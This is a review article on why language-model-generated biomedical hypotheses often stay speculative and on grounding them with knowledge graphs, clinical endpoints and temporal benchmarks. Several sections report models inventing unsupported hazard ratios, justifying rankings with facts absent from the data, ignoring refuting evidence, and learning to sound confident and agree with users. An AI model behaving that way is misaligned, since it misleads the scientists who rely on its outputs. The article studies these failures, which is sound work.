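# Why scientific hypotheses written by language models often stay speculative, and how knowledge graphs and clinical endpoints are used to ground them

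## What a testable biomedical hypothesis contains

A biomedical hypothesis is a proposed explanation or prediction about the body, a disease or a treatment. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav et al., 2025) uses the philosopher Karl Popper's definition of a hypothesis as a tentative explanation, worded so that observation could test it and show it to be false. Scientists have mostly written hypotheses from their own reading and experience. Many now also ask a language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text, to write them.

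Hypotheses written by language models often read well. A model can write about a gene and a cancer in a specialist's vocabulary, naming a pathway and a patient group, but a specialist may find that no evidence supports the pathway and that the paragraph contains no measurable outcome. Nasser, Pesantez Borja and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, write that many generated hypotheses remain "speculative, weakly interpretable, or disconnected from clinically actionable endpoints". This is an impression, since they give no count, and the remark introduces their own system. Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues (2025), who also build such tools, similarly write in *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval* that language models often produce false facts, which lead to scientifically implausible hypotheses.

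SAGE is a team of agents that proposes biomarkers for bladder cancer. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, calling tools such as databases or code. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body that indicates a biological state, a prognosis or a likely response to treatment.

### The parts of a hypothesis

In Raynaud's phenomenon, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow so much that blood stops reaching them. Hardly any result could count against the hypothesis "Fish oil may help people with Raynaud's." The table sets it beside a version that a study could test, which follows the design of a trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*.

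| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with Raynaud's | Patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, with separate results for those who have it alone (primary) and those who have it alongside another disease such as scleroderma (secondary) |
| Variables | Fish oil | Twelve fish-oil capsules a day, containing 3.96 g and 2.64 g of two omega-3 fatty acids, against twelve capsules of olive oil |
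| Mechanism | "Good for the circulation" | Omega-3 fatty acids improve the way blood vessels respond when the blood supply falls |
| Predicted direction | "May help" | A longer time before an attack begins |
| Outcome | None | Minutes before blood flow and blood pressure in a cooled finger cease |

Each entry on the right rules out a way to misread the result. Without a comparison group, patients who started the capsules in February and felt better in May might have improved only because the weather got warmer. Without a stated direction, a shorter time to an attack would also count as fish oil "playing a role". The outcome also needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, so the trial used a stopwatch and a gauge on the finger.

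A hypothesis can be tested without a mechanism. The investigators could have compared the two kinds of capsule with no theory about why one should work. The template that SAGE's agents fill in has fields for population, variables, outcome, expected direction and whether the necessary data exist, but none for mechanism, which other steps of the system supply. A supported mechanism is still useful because researchers can test very few of the ideas open to them, and it gives them a reason to pick this one. It also helps them interpret a failure. If the capsules never changed the behaviour of the vessels, the dose may have been too small. If the vessels changed but the attacks went on as before, the theory was wrong.

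A hypothesis can be detailed and still be unsupported. Nasser and colleagues give an early output of their system about ADRM1, a gene involved in breaking down proteins inside cells. The model predicted that among men who develop bladder cancer after radiotherapy, high ADRM1 activity would be associated with 1.8 to 2.2 times the hazard of death and a 35–40% lower rate of response to cisplatin chemotherapy. It defined "high" as the top quarter of patients and proposed faster destruction of DNA repair proteins as the mechanism. No evidence supported the figures, and Nasser and colleagues describe such numbers as a common form of hallucination, in which a model fluently invents facts.

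They then instructed the model to avoid effect sizes that it could not support. The new version was shorter: in men with bladder cancer after pelvic radiotherapy, high ADRM1 expression predicts a poorer response to chemotherapy and reduced overall survival. Nasser and colleagues call this testable, and it is, since it has a population, a variable, a direction and two outcomes. But the rewrite also dropped the mechanism and the cut-off for "high", which made the hypothesis harder to refute. Whoever runs the study now has to choose a cut-off, and choosing it after seeing the survival data makes it easy to find an effect that isn't there. A better edit would have kept the cut-off and removed only the numbers that had no source.

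### Coherence, interpretability and an endpoint

To avoid being speculative, a biomedical hypothesis should be biologically coherent, interpretable, and tied to an actionable clinical endpoint. It is coherent when its steps fit each other and what biologists already know. It is interpretable when a reader can tell what each variable is and why it should matter. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in patients to judge an effect, such as death from any cause or time to relapse. The endpoint is actionable when the result would change what a doctor or patient does.

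A hypothesis can easily meet one demand and miss another. Pu, Beck and Verspoor (2025), in *Enriched knowledge representation in biological fields*, use as an example a published statement that, in Alzheimer's disease, the protein ApoE in neurons raises the level of certain immune molecules and so drives the loss of particular neurons. A biologist can follow every step, but the statement includes nothing that a doctor could measure in a patient. A neural network, by contrast, might score tumour images so that patients with high scores die sooner. Survival is a firm endpoint, but nobody could explain what feature of the tumour the score reflects. Someone might also notice that patients whose biopsies the laboratory scanned on a Monday live longer. That claim is easy to understand and its outcome is measurable, but no biology connects the day of the scan to survival.

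Being actionable is the requirement that people most often take for granted. The ADRM1 rewrite has two endpoints, survival and response to chemotherapy. Knowing that a patient will probably die sooner does not help a doctor choose a treatment, but knowing that the patient will probably not respond to chemotherapy might, if another treatment is available.

Nasser and colleagues think that the field has split along these lines. They say that systems from the machine-learning community are built for novelty and neglect biological grounding and clinical feasibility, while systems from biomedical research are built for diagnosis and prognosis but often depend on black-box models that offer no biological explanation. They are describing their competitors, and the description is rather sweeping, but it explains why SAGE's designers ask for all three qualities at once.

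### Swanson and the fish-oil hypothesis

In the mid-1980s, Don R. Swanson of the University of Chicago's library school combined two bodies of medical literature that had no citations in common and proposed, for the first time, that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. As Pu and colleagues explain, papers on Raynaud's linked successful treatment to thinner blood, platelets less likely to clump, and vessels less likely to constrict. Papers on dietary fish oil reported the same changes. If fish oil is A, the changes are B, and relief from Raynaud's is C, then the fish-oil papers reported that A leads to B and the Raynaud's papers that B leads to C, so perhaps A leads to C. Researchers now call this the A-B-C model, and the search for such links literature-based discovery.

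The "perhaps" is necessary because the last step is not a deduction. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thinner blood might accompany recovery without causing it. So the A-B-C model yields a candidate hypothesis with a proposed mechanism, and someone still has to add the population, dose, comparison and outcome.

DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah randomly assigned 32 patients with Raynaud's to fish oil or olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's in whom the investigators could induce an attack at the start, five of the eleven on fish oil no longer had one at the six- or twelve-week visit, against one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit. The trial therefore supported Swanson's hypothesis, which was about Raynaud's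 in general, only for the primary form, and that support rests on a comparison of twenty people with a p-value of 0.05.

In the letter *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial as support for the method but did not claim that the hypothesis had prompted the trial.

Very little follow-up research appeared after that. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil and found five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own. The fourth was the 1989 trial, and the fifth reported no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of the blood proteins. Wren nevertheless refers to the "subsequent proof" of Swanson's idea, though one trial of 32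 people is not enough to prove it.

A later meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009), was less favourable. It included three trials of essential fatty acids, the family to which omega-3s belong, and found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements studied. Most of the trials were negative, of poor quality and from before 1990. A 2025 review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites the 1989 trial for a possible benefit. The question still matters in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration has approved no therapy for Raynaud's and difficulties of study design have hampered trials, according to Frech, Frech and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Strategies for a Pharmaceutical Approach to Pain*.

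The founding success of literature-based discovery, which Alkan and colleagues call a landmark, is a coherent and readable hypothesis supported by one small favourable trial. Most hypotheses never get that far, but this one is still a long way from being a treatment.

### From A, B and C to a knowledge graph

Swanson's method depended on a person reading patiently. To let a computer apply it, researchers store the links in a knowledge graph, a database of entities (genes, drugs, diseases) joined by typed relations such as "inhibits" or "is associated with". Pu and colleagues use Swanson's own case as an example, with "fish oil" and "Raynaud's syndrome" as two nodes of the graph and "ameliorate" as a possible relation between them. A triple is one recorded relation with its subject and object. A path is a chain of triples that links two entities through others, as Swanson's argument links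 fish oil to Raynaud's through blood viscosity.

Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, tried to rebuild Swanson's whole argument in this form. They used software to extract relations from the biomedical literature, joined these into graphs and added background knowledge where the literature left gaps. They found 16 more detailed links behind the three well-known ones, and their method recovered 14 of the 19. They called the process semi-automatic and concluded that the A-B-C scheme was too simple to express his reasoning.

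A path through a knowledge graph is useful because a reader can check it link by link. In the graph that Tyagin and colleagues built, every link carries the identifiers of the papers in which its two concepts appear together. Researchers use "grounding" to mean tying a claim to an outside source that a reader can check, whether a database relation, a paper or patient data. A language model that must explain a hypothesis along such a path has less room to make up a mechanism, or at least a reader can more easily catch one it made up.

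Of the parts listed in the table above, a path supplies the variables and a candidate mechanism. It may also supply the predicted direction if its relations have a direction. It does not supply the dose, the comparison group or the number of minutes on the stopwatch, and it includes a clinical endpoint only if the graph's builders put endpoints in the graph.

Paths are also easy to find, and the hard part is deciding which ones deserve attention. Wren built a network from almost 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical papers, with about 113,000 objects and 10.9 million associations between them. In such a network, even an obscure term usually has at least one very well-connected neighbour, which connects it indirectly to most of the others. When Wren ranked everything that shared intermediates with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared intermediates and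 1,512th by a score meant to favour specific links over general ones.

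## Why language models tend to produce speculative hypotheses

Wren's program ranked more than a thousand candidates above fish oil, but a reader could trace its links back to MEDLINE records. A language model asked about Raynaud's returns a few readable paragraphs, and there may be no record supporting any of them. Some of what it writes will be right, but the way developers train and test these models does little to keep them within the evidence, and several factors lead them beyond it.

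### Training on likely text

A language model is trained on a large body of text to give high probability to the words that actually come next. True sentences are often likely ones too, which is why this method works as well as it does. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, it will produce some incorrect ones through ordinary statistical error.

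Biomedical papers contain many sentences like "High expression of gene X predicts resistance to drug Y," so a language model learns the form thoroughly. Whether the claim holds for a particular gene and drug may depend on a single paper, or on an experiment that nobody has done. For a new hypothesis, nobody has done the experiment, so the model can draw only on the form and whatever related facts it absorbed, because the answer isn't in its training text.

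The unsupported figures SAGE's model gave for ADRM1 probably arose this way. Papers on prognostic genes usually report a hazard ratio, and a ratio of about 2 is common, so a plausible-sounding hypothesis includes one.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors on every input. The proof would hold even if a model made only one rare error, so it doesn't show how often a biologist should expect errors.

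### Facts without their sources

A language model often reproduces a relation between a gene and a drug without its source or the patients in whom it held, although a scientist who mentions the relation can usually give both.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Anthropic's model Claude a table of 100 genes for each of four cancers. Claude had to pick the 20 best drug targets using only the numbers in the table, such as how often tumours carry a mutation in each gene. It received each table twice, once with the gene names and once with codes such as Gene_088. In colorectal cancer, the gene KRAS ranked fifth under its code and first under its name. The justification for ranking it first included the phrase "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", although the table contained no information about inhibitors.

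The remark is true but incomplete. The drugs it refers to, sotorasib and adagrasib, bind only one mutant form of the KRAS protein, which few colorectal tumours carry. The model repeated what is commonly said about the gene but left out this condition. Someone who saw only this answer could not have told which part came from the data.

Giving the model all the evidence helps less than one might expect. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) used two language models to write clinical letters about 240 invented patients with advanced lung cancer. They then gave a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, either 80 or 160 of the letters and asked for one novel, clinically relevant hypothesis per run. One hypothesis was that patients with a KRAS mutation who receive immunotherapy are more likely to develop severe colitis if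 they also have an STK11 mutation. An oncologist checked whether the letters supported the model's justification.

With 80 letters, all five justifications were fully correct. With 160, one was fully correct, two were partly correct and two were wrong. The model could find the facts, since it could extract most variables from all 240 letters with more than 98% accuracy. But its answers to counting questions also became less exact as the number of letters grew, so it may have confused which details belonged to which person.

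The oncologist also rated biological plausibility, and those ratings moved in the opposite direction. Two of the five hypotheses from 80 letters received the top rating, compared with four of the five from 160, including both with wrong justifications. Ten hypotheses and one rater make a very small sample, and the patients were fictional, so even a correct justification is not evidence about lung cancer. Still, the expert found hypotheses plausible even when the data did not support the model's justifications.

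### The pull of famous genes

Like KRAS, PTEN ranked higher when Cuccarese's model was given its name, rising from 15th to 3rd in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The less familiar gene DPP8, which had the strongest signal of its kind in the table, fell from 3rd to 9th. Names mattered least in acute myeloid leukaemia, where the numbers separated the candidates clearly and the top-20 lists produced with and without names shared 90% of their genes. In glioblastoma, where the numbers were ambiguous, the lists shared 75%. The model seems to rely more on a gene's reputation when the data are weak, as they usually are for a new hypothesis.

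The lists with and without names recovered the same number of targets of approved drugs, and Cuccarese does not claim that the lists without names are better. Knowing that a gene is druggable is useful, but he objects that nobody can see how much of the ranking comes from that knowledge.

The preference appears in other tasks too. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on questions about human genes and found them much more accurate on well-studied genes than on rarely mentioned genes with provisional names. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* similarly reports that models looking for the gene behind a patient's disease ranked a gene higher if ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, held more submissions about it. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same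 preference in multiple-choice questions.

*LitGene* notes that researchers concentrate on a small subset of genes. A model trained on their papers picks up the same imbalance. A human specialist in an obscure gene can correct for it slightly by knowing that gene well.

Asking several models instead of one adds little variety to the hypotheses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 52 biology papers to 12 models from four companies and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. Hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.69 for similarity, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.76 for repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.6 distinct ideas, and ten from ten models to about 3.1. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from the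 later stage of training, in which developers tune models towards answers that people prefer, but their experiment could not separate this from the effect of shared training text.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models from different families chose genes from similar pathways to test in CRISPR screens, which are experiments that disrupt many genes to see which ones matter. The models favoured RNA and protein metabolism and neglected developmental biology.

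### A wrong guess costs nothing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited tests and finds that all of them score answers this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had a better than even chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues regard the current scoring as the main reason false statements persist, and would rather change it in the dominant tests than add new tests for hallucination.

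Language models produce speculative hypotheses partly because most hypotheses are never tested. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah had to recruit 32 patients and chill their fingers over many weeks to learn whether fish oil worked. A scientist who runs a trial like that on a bad idea has less money and a worse reputation when proposing the next one. A bad idea has no effect on the model that wrote it unless someone runs the experiment and feeds back the result, which rarely happens.

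Journals seldom publish failures, so a language model's training text covers drugs that worked but includes almost nothing about those that laboratories dropped. Those failures are informative. Bisht and colleagues cite Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), who trained a model on unpublished failed chemical syntheses and found that it chose better reaction conditions than experienced chemists did.

In an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. So an agent may carry on as before even when a result contradicts its hypothesis.

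### What judges reward

After the first stage of training, developers usually have people compare a model's answers and train it to give answers like the ones those people preferred. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound sure. People also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale*, so a scientist who hints at a favourite gene may get it back as a hypothesis.

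Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the output of another, and the judge has preferences of its own. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to articles about patients, students and surveys. The two models favoured different topics, so at least one of them must have been biased, though the articles on cells may really have been better. A judge like GPT-OSS-120B could therefore give a hypothesis a lower score for being about patients, even though a clinical endpoint has to be measured in patients.

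Novelty is harder to judge, and more novel ideas tend to have less support. Alkan and colleagues describe how automated scoring often estimates originality by an idea's distance from existing publications, but a false idea can also be far from them. In the oncology-letters study, the prompt asked for something novel, but only two of the ten hypotheses earned the top rating for novelty, and those two had the lowest ratings for plausibility.

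### Predicting what researchers found next

Researchers can measure how often a model's hypotheses are true only if someone has already tested them. They can do this with a temporal hold-out, in which they give the system only knowledge from before a certain date and score its predictions against later findings.

TruthHypo, a benchmark from *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), draws on PubTator 3, a large knowledge graph of relations extracted from biomedical papers. Its "seen" part contains relations from papers published before 2023. Its "unseen" part contains relations that more than one paper reported from 2024 on, excluding any pair of entities already connected in the seen part. The benchmark also includes pairs with no recorded relation.

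This produced 2,024 questions: 1,209 about a chemical and a gene, 547 about two genes, and 268 about a disease and a gene. Each question names the pair and offers three answers, such as a positive correlation, a negative correlation or no relation. The models answered from memory alone or also used chains of relations from the seen graph, papers from before 2023, or both. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

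| Model | Memory alone | With graph | With papers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 44 | 45 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52 | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 59 | 57 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 62 | 61 | 67 |

Always choosing the most common answer to each type of question would score 41%, so the smallest model had almost no skill. It predicted a relation for about 97% of the pairs, when only two thirds had one. Larger models were more selective. GPT-4o with both sources correctly predicted whether a relation existed for 84% of the pairs, but was right about both existence and direction for only 67%. Direction matters in medicine because a drug that raises a harmful protein instead of lowering it could make a patient worse.

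The extra material raised GPT-4o's score by five points but lowered the smallest model's. Xiong and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to combine this material with what they learned in training.

The scores could be too low, because "no relation" means only that the graph contained no link, and a model marked wrong for predicting one may have found a real link not yet recorded. They could also overstate a model's ability to generate hypotheses, because the test gives the model a pair and three choices, while a scientist who asks for a hypothesis usually wants the model to find the pair.

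### Does grounding predict truth?

Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, which measures how much of a model's reasoning is supported by recorded knowledge. A language model first breaks the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves up to eight papers from before 2023 and any relations in the seen graph between the entities in the claim. A language model then decides whether this material fully supports the claim. The groundedness score is the percentage of claims that are supported.

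When GPT-4o-mini reasoned from memory, KnowHD found no support in the graph or the papers for 21% to 26% of its claims, depending on the type of question.

Better-grounded answers were more often correct. On chemical–gene questions with both sources, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when its KnowHD groundedness score was above 80%. Xiong and colleagues also had the model write five answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This raised accuracy from 60% to 63% when the model had both sources. When it relied on memory alone, taking the majority answer among the five was more accurate than choosing by KnowHD score, 62% against 60%.

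More than a quarter of the well-grounded chemical–gene answers were still wrong. Some reported no association despite supporting evidence. Others paraphrased the material without forming a hypothesis, and a paraphrase of an accurate paper scores very well on groundedness.

The last experiment used open-ended hypotheses. Two experts saw 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and picked the well-grounded one as more likely to be true 59% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027. But 59% of 54 is 32, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak support. The experts could also judge only how plausible the hypotheses seemed, since nobody had tested them.

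### When the model has already read the answer

A temporal hold-out works only if the model has not already learned the later findings. Researchers can keep later papers out of the graph and the search results, but they cannot remove them from a model already trained on them. If the training data include the 2024 papers, a question about a 2024 discovery tests the model's memory. This is an old problem in machine learning, called leakage. Bisht and colleagues cite a survey of 294 papers in 17 fields in which correcting for leakage eliminated the apparent advantage of complex models over simple ones.

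Xiong and colleagues chose models whose training data ended before 2024, but papers from 2023 belong to neither part of the graph. A relation first reported in mid-2023 and repeated twice in 2024 would therefore count as unseen, even though the first report could have been in the models' training data. A 2026 model has very probably been trained on the test papers, so a high score from one would be hard to interpret. The TruthHypo figures are best read as a record of what models could do in 2024.

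Hiding the names, as Cuccarese did, is a partial remedy. It can fail when the model can still recognise the gene from the data. For example, a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal tumours is almost certainly KRAS. Hiding the names also keeps the model from using knowledge that it could legitimately use.

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models and guarded more carefully against leakage. It started from 988 finished documents, including biomedical papers. One agent reconstructed what was known before each document's conclusion, using only sources that predated the document, and a second agent checked whether this background gave the answer away. A model then proposed a hypothesis from the background. An LLM judge compared the proposals and the document's own hypothesis in pairs, without knowing the source of each.

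In biomedicine, five models' hypotheses ranked above the papers' own, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first. Zhong and colleagues report that the rankings agree well with those of human experts. However, the judge scored grounding in the background, insight and justification. It could not assess whether a hypothesis was true, and the papers' hypotheses had at least been tested. The ranking shows that the best 2026 models write hypotheses that look at least as good as published ones, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would survive an experiment.

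### The arithmetic of a positive result

The share of hypotheses that are true to begin with affects how well experiments can sort the good from the bad, so it matters how many are wrong.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it, R, are then 100 to 100,000, or 1/1000. Each study has a power of 0.8, meaning that it detects a true effect 80% of the time. Its alpha is 0.05, so it reports an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. The laboratory gets 80 true positives and 5,000 false ones, and only 80 of its 5,080 positive findings, about 1.6%, are real. In general:

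share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + alpha)

If R is instead 1/10, there are 1,000 true hypotheses for every 10,000 false ones. The same studies then give 800 true positives and 500 false ones, so about 62% of the positive findings are real. The experiments are the same as before, and only the quality of the hypotheses has changed.

Grounding helps only if it raises R, and TruthHypo allows a rough estimate of how much it did so with 2024 models. GPT-4o with both sources reported a relation for 89% of related pairs and about 28% of unrelated ones. A reported relation therefore multiplies the odds by 89/28, or about 3.2. If R starts at 1/1000, it becomes 3.2/1000, and the share of positive findings that are true rises from 1.6% to about 5%. To reach 62%, a reported relation would have to multiply the odds by 100.

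The starting odds here are illustrative, because nobody knows R for the hypotheses that models write. R will be much higher for a well-studied pathway than for pairs of genes picked at random. The calculation also assumes that each study tests one hypothesis honestly, and testing many on the same patients makes false positives more likely.

### In defence of speculation

Speculation is not a fault in itself. A hypothesis is tentative by definition, and one that never went beyond the evidence would only summarize it. Swanson's claim that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's syndrome was speculative until researchers tested it by cooling patients' fingers.

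Strict grounding can also exclude the best ideas. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. He won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation because it disagreed with the training text. KnowHD would also have given it a low score, because no earlier paper supported it.

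Speculative hypotheses are also more practical to pursue where tests are easy to repeat. With a power of 0.8 and an alpha of 0.05, each positive study multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. A hypothesis that starts at 1/1000 has a 1.6% chance of being true after one positive study, about 20% after two independent ones and about 80% after three. A laboratory that can repeat a cell experiment in a week can therefore start with unlikely hypotheses, while a hospital that has to enrol patients for two years has more reason to require supporting evidence first.

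Speculation does harm when it reads like established fact, but models may be able to mark the difference. According to work cited in *The System Hallucination Scale*, larger models can judge fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are to be right. A model could therefore flag its weaker claims if developers stopped training it to sound sure.

Newer models also make fewer of the errors described here. When Huang and colleagues asked about gene facts that no database records, newer and larger models were more likely to choose the correct response, that no answer exists. On the whole test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 46 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 62, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

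A Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. It also found that the newest models almost never invent references. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") that three weaknesses grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

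## What a biomedical knowledge graph records, and where it misleads

A model that no longer invents references still needs a source of biological facts, and many developers give it a knowledge graph. How much this helps depends on what the graph contains. Some graphs merge databases that experts compiled by hand, while others store relations that software extracted from millions of papers.

### Merging databases

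*Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* (Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues, 2017) describes Hetionet, a graph merged from 29 public resources and used to look for new uses of approved drugs. Its 11,571 links between drugs and the proteins they bind come from databases such as DrugBank and BindingDB, whose curators collected them from the literature. Each of these links includes references to the supporting publications.

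Most of the difficulty comes from matching names across databases. Each database has its own identifiers, and a drug that kept two of them would become two nodes, each with only some of its relations. Builders therefore pick one vocabulary for each type of entity and translate other identifiers into it, which can lose detail. Hetionet has only 137 diseases, so its builders mapped primary progressive multiple sclerosis, a form that worsens steadily from the start, onto the single node for multiple sclerosis. Many drugs that help the more common relapsing form do little for the progressive one, but the graph can't record that difference.

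A finer vocabulary can also mislead, by listing more subtypes of a disease than clinicians recognize. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, merged 20 resources into PrimeKG, which covers 17,080 diseases. They note that clinicians have identified three subtypes of autism, while the medical vocabularies they had to reconcile list 192, 37 and 6.

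The largest of the merged graphs is SPOKE, which Morris, Soman and colleagues built from 41 databases and rebuild every week (*The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)*, 2023). By September 2025 it had about 44.7 million nodes, according to *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026). About 39.5 million of those are proteins, many from bacteria and other organisms, and only about 11,700 are diseases. A graph's total size is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers a particular illness.

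These graphs also contain links that no curator entered. Hetionet links a disease to a symptom if the two were topics of the same MEDLINE articles more often than expected by chance. A doctor would recognise most of these links, but nobody checked them one by one.

### From a sentence to a triple

The US National Library of Medicine developed SemRep, a program that extracts triples from biomedical abstracts. Its output fills the public database SemMedDB. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020) explains the process with a veterinary sentence that includes the words "pyelonephritis in cattle most commonly result from ascending urinary tract infection". Pyelonephritis is an inflammation of the kidney.

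The first step is entity recognition. SemRep divides the sentence into short phrases and picks out "pyelonephritis", "cattle" and "urinary tract infection". Next comes name matching, in which it looks up each phrase in a large collection of medical vocabularies and replaces it with a standard identifier, so that different names for a disease lead to the same node. The last step is relation extraction. One of SemRep's 1,366 hand-written rules treats the verb "result" followed by "from" as a sign of causation, with the cause after "from". Another list confirms that one disease may cause another. SemRep then stores the triple:

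urinary tract infection – causes – pyelonephritis

A separate triple records only that pyelonephritis occurs in cattle. The triples leave out "most commonly" and "ascending." Losing these details does little harm here, because infections that climb the urinary tract are also the usual cause in people. But a causal triple from a mouse study would look the same as one from a study of patients, and a reader would have to check the original sentence to tell them apart.

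Name matching causes 26.9% of the errors, more than any other part of the process. The developers had to stop SemRep from matching the word "best" to an inherited eye disease named after a Dr Best, and their list of such exclusions has 706 entries.

Kilicoglu and colleagues compared SemRep's output with 1,371 triples that people had marked in 500 sentences. Of the triples SemRep extracted, 55% were right (precision), and it found 34% of the marked triples (recall). These figures rose to 69% and 42% when the researchers accepted near-equivalent concepts and ignored mistakes in the marking. At 69% precision, a path of three extracted triples would have all three right only about a third of the time, if the errors were independent (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). Relations extracted from many papers are more reliable, but new hypotheses are most likely to come from relations found in a single paper.

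PubTator 3, the source of the questions in the TruthHypo benchmark, uses neural networks in place of most of the hand-written rules. *PubTator 3.0* (Wei, Allot and colleagues, 2024) reports an F-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, of 83.8% for names and 82.0% for relations. SemRep's strict score was 42% on its own test, so the two systems' scores are not directly comparable. PubTator 3 recognises names in full articles but extracts relations only from abstracts, so a condition that a paper mentions only in its methods section is left out of the graph.

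| Resource | Built from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hetionet (2017) | 29 public resources | 47,031 nodes, 2.25 million relations |
| PrimeKG (2023) | 20 resources | 129,375 nodes, 4.05 million relations |
| SPOKE (September 2025) | Dozens of databases | 44.7 million nodes, 132.7 million relations |
| SemMedDB (2019) | 29 million abstracts | 98 million triples |
| PubTator 3 (2024) | 36 million abstracts | 33 million relations between 8.8 million distinct pairs |

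Manual curation and automated text mining have started to merge. Curators at the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, one of PrimeKG's sources, found that PubTator's identifiers for genes, chemicals, diseases and species matched their own. *Integrating AI-powered text mining from PubTator into the manual curation workflow* describes how they adopted the tool.

### Predicting missing links

Before language models, researchers usually got hypotheses from a graph by link prediction. They scored pairs of nodes with no recorded relation, such as a drug and a disease, and took the highest-scoring pairs as candidates.

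Counting the paths between two nodes is the obvious way to score them, but it favours nodes that are connected to nearly everything, as Wren found when so many terms shared intermediates with Raynaud's. Himmelstein and Baranzini (2015), in *Heterogeneous Network Edge Prediction*, introduced a score that gives such paths less weight. A node's degree is its number of relations, here counting only those of the type that the path uses. The score of a pair is

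score = sum over all paths of (d₁ × d₂ × … )^(−w)

where the d's are the degrees at both ends of every link in the path. They found that w = 0.4 worked best. If w were 0, the score would simply be the number of paths.

An invented example graph has two drugs (X and Y), two genes (G and H) and two diseases (D and E). Drug X binds the products of both genes, and drug Y binds only the product of H. Gene G is associated with disease D, and gene H with both diseases. The graph contains no treatments, so all four drug-disease pairs are open questions. Each path from a drug through a gene to a disease has two links, and each link has a degree at both ends. The four degrees are the number of genes linked to the drug, drugs linked to the gene, diseases linked to the gene, and genes linked to the disease.

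| Pair | Path through | Degrees multiplied | Path score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and D | G | 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| | H | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 0.33 | |
| Y and E | H | 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Y and D | H | 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| X and E | H | 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

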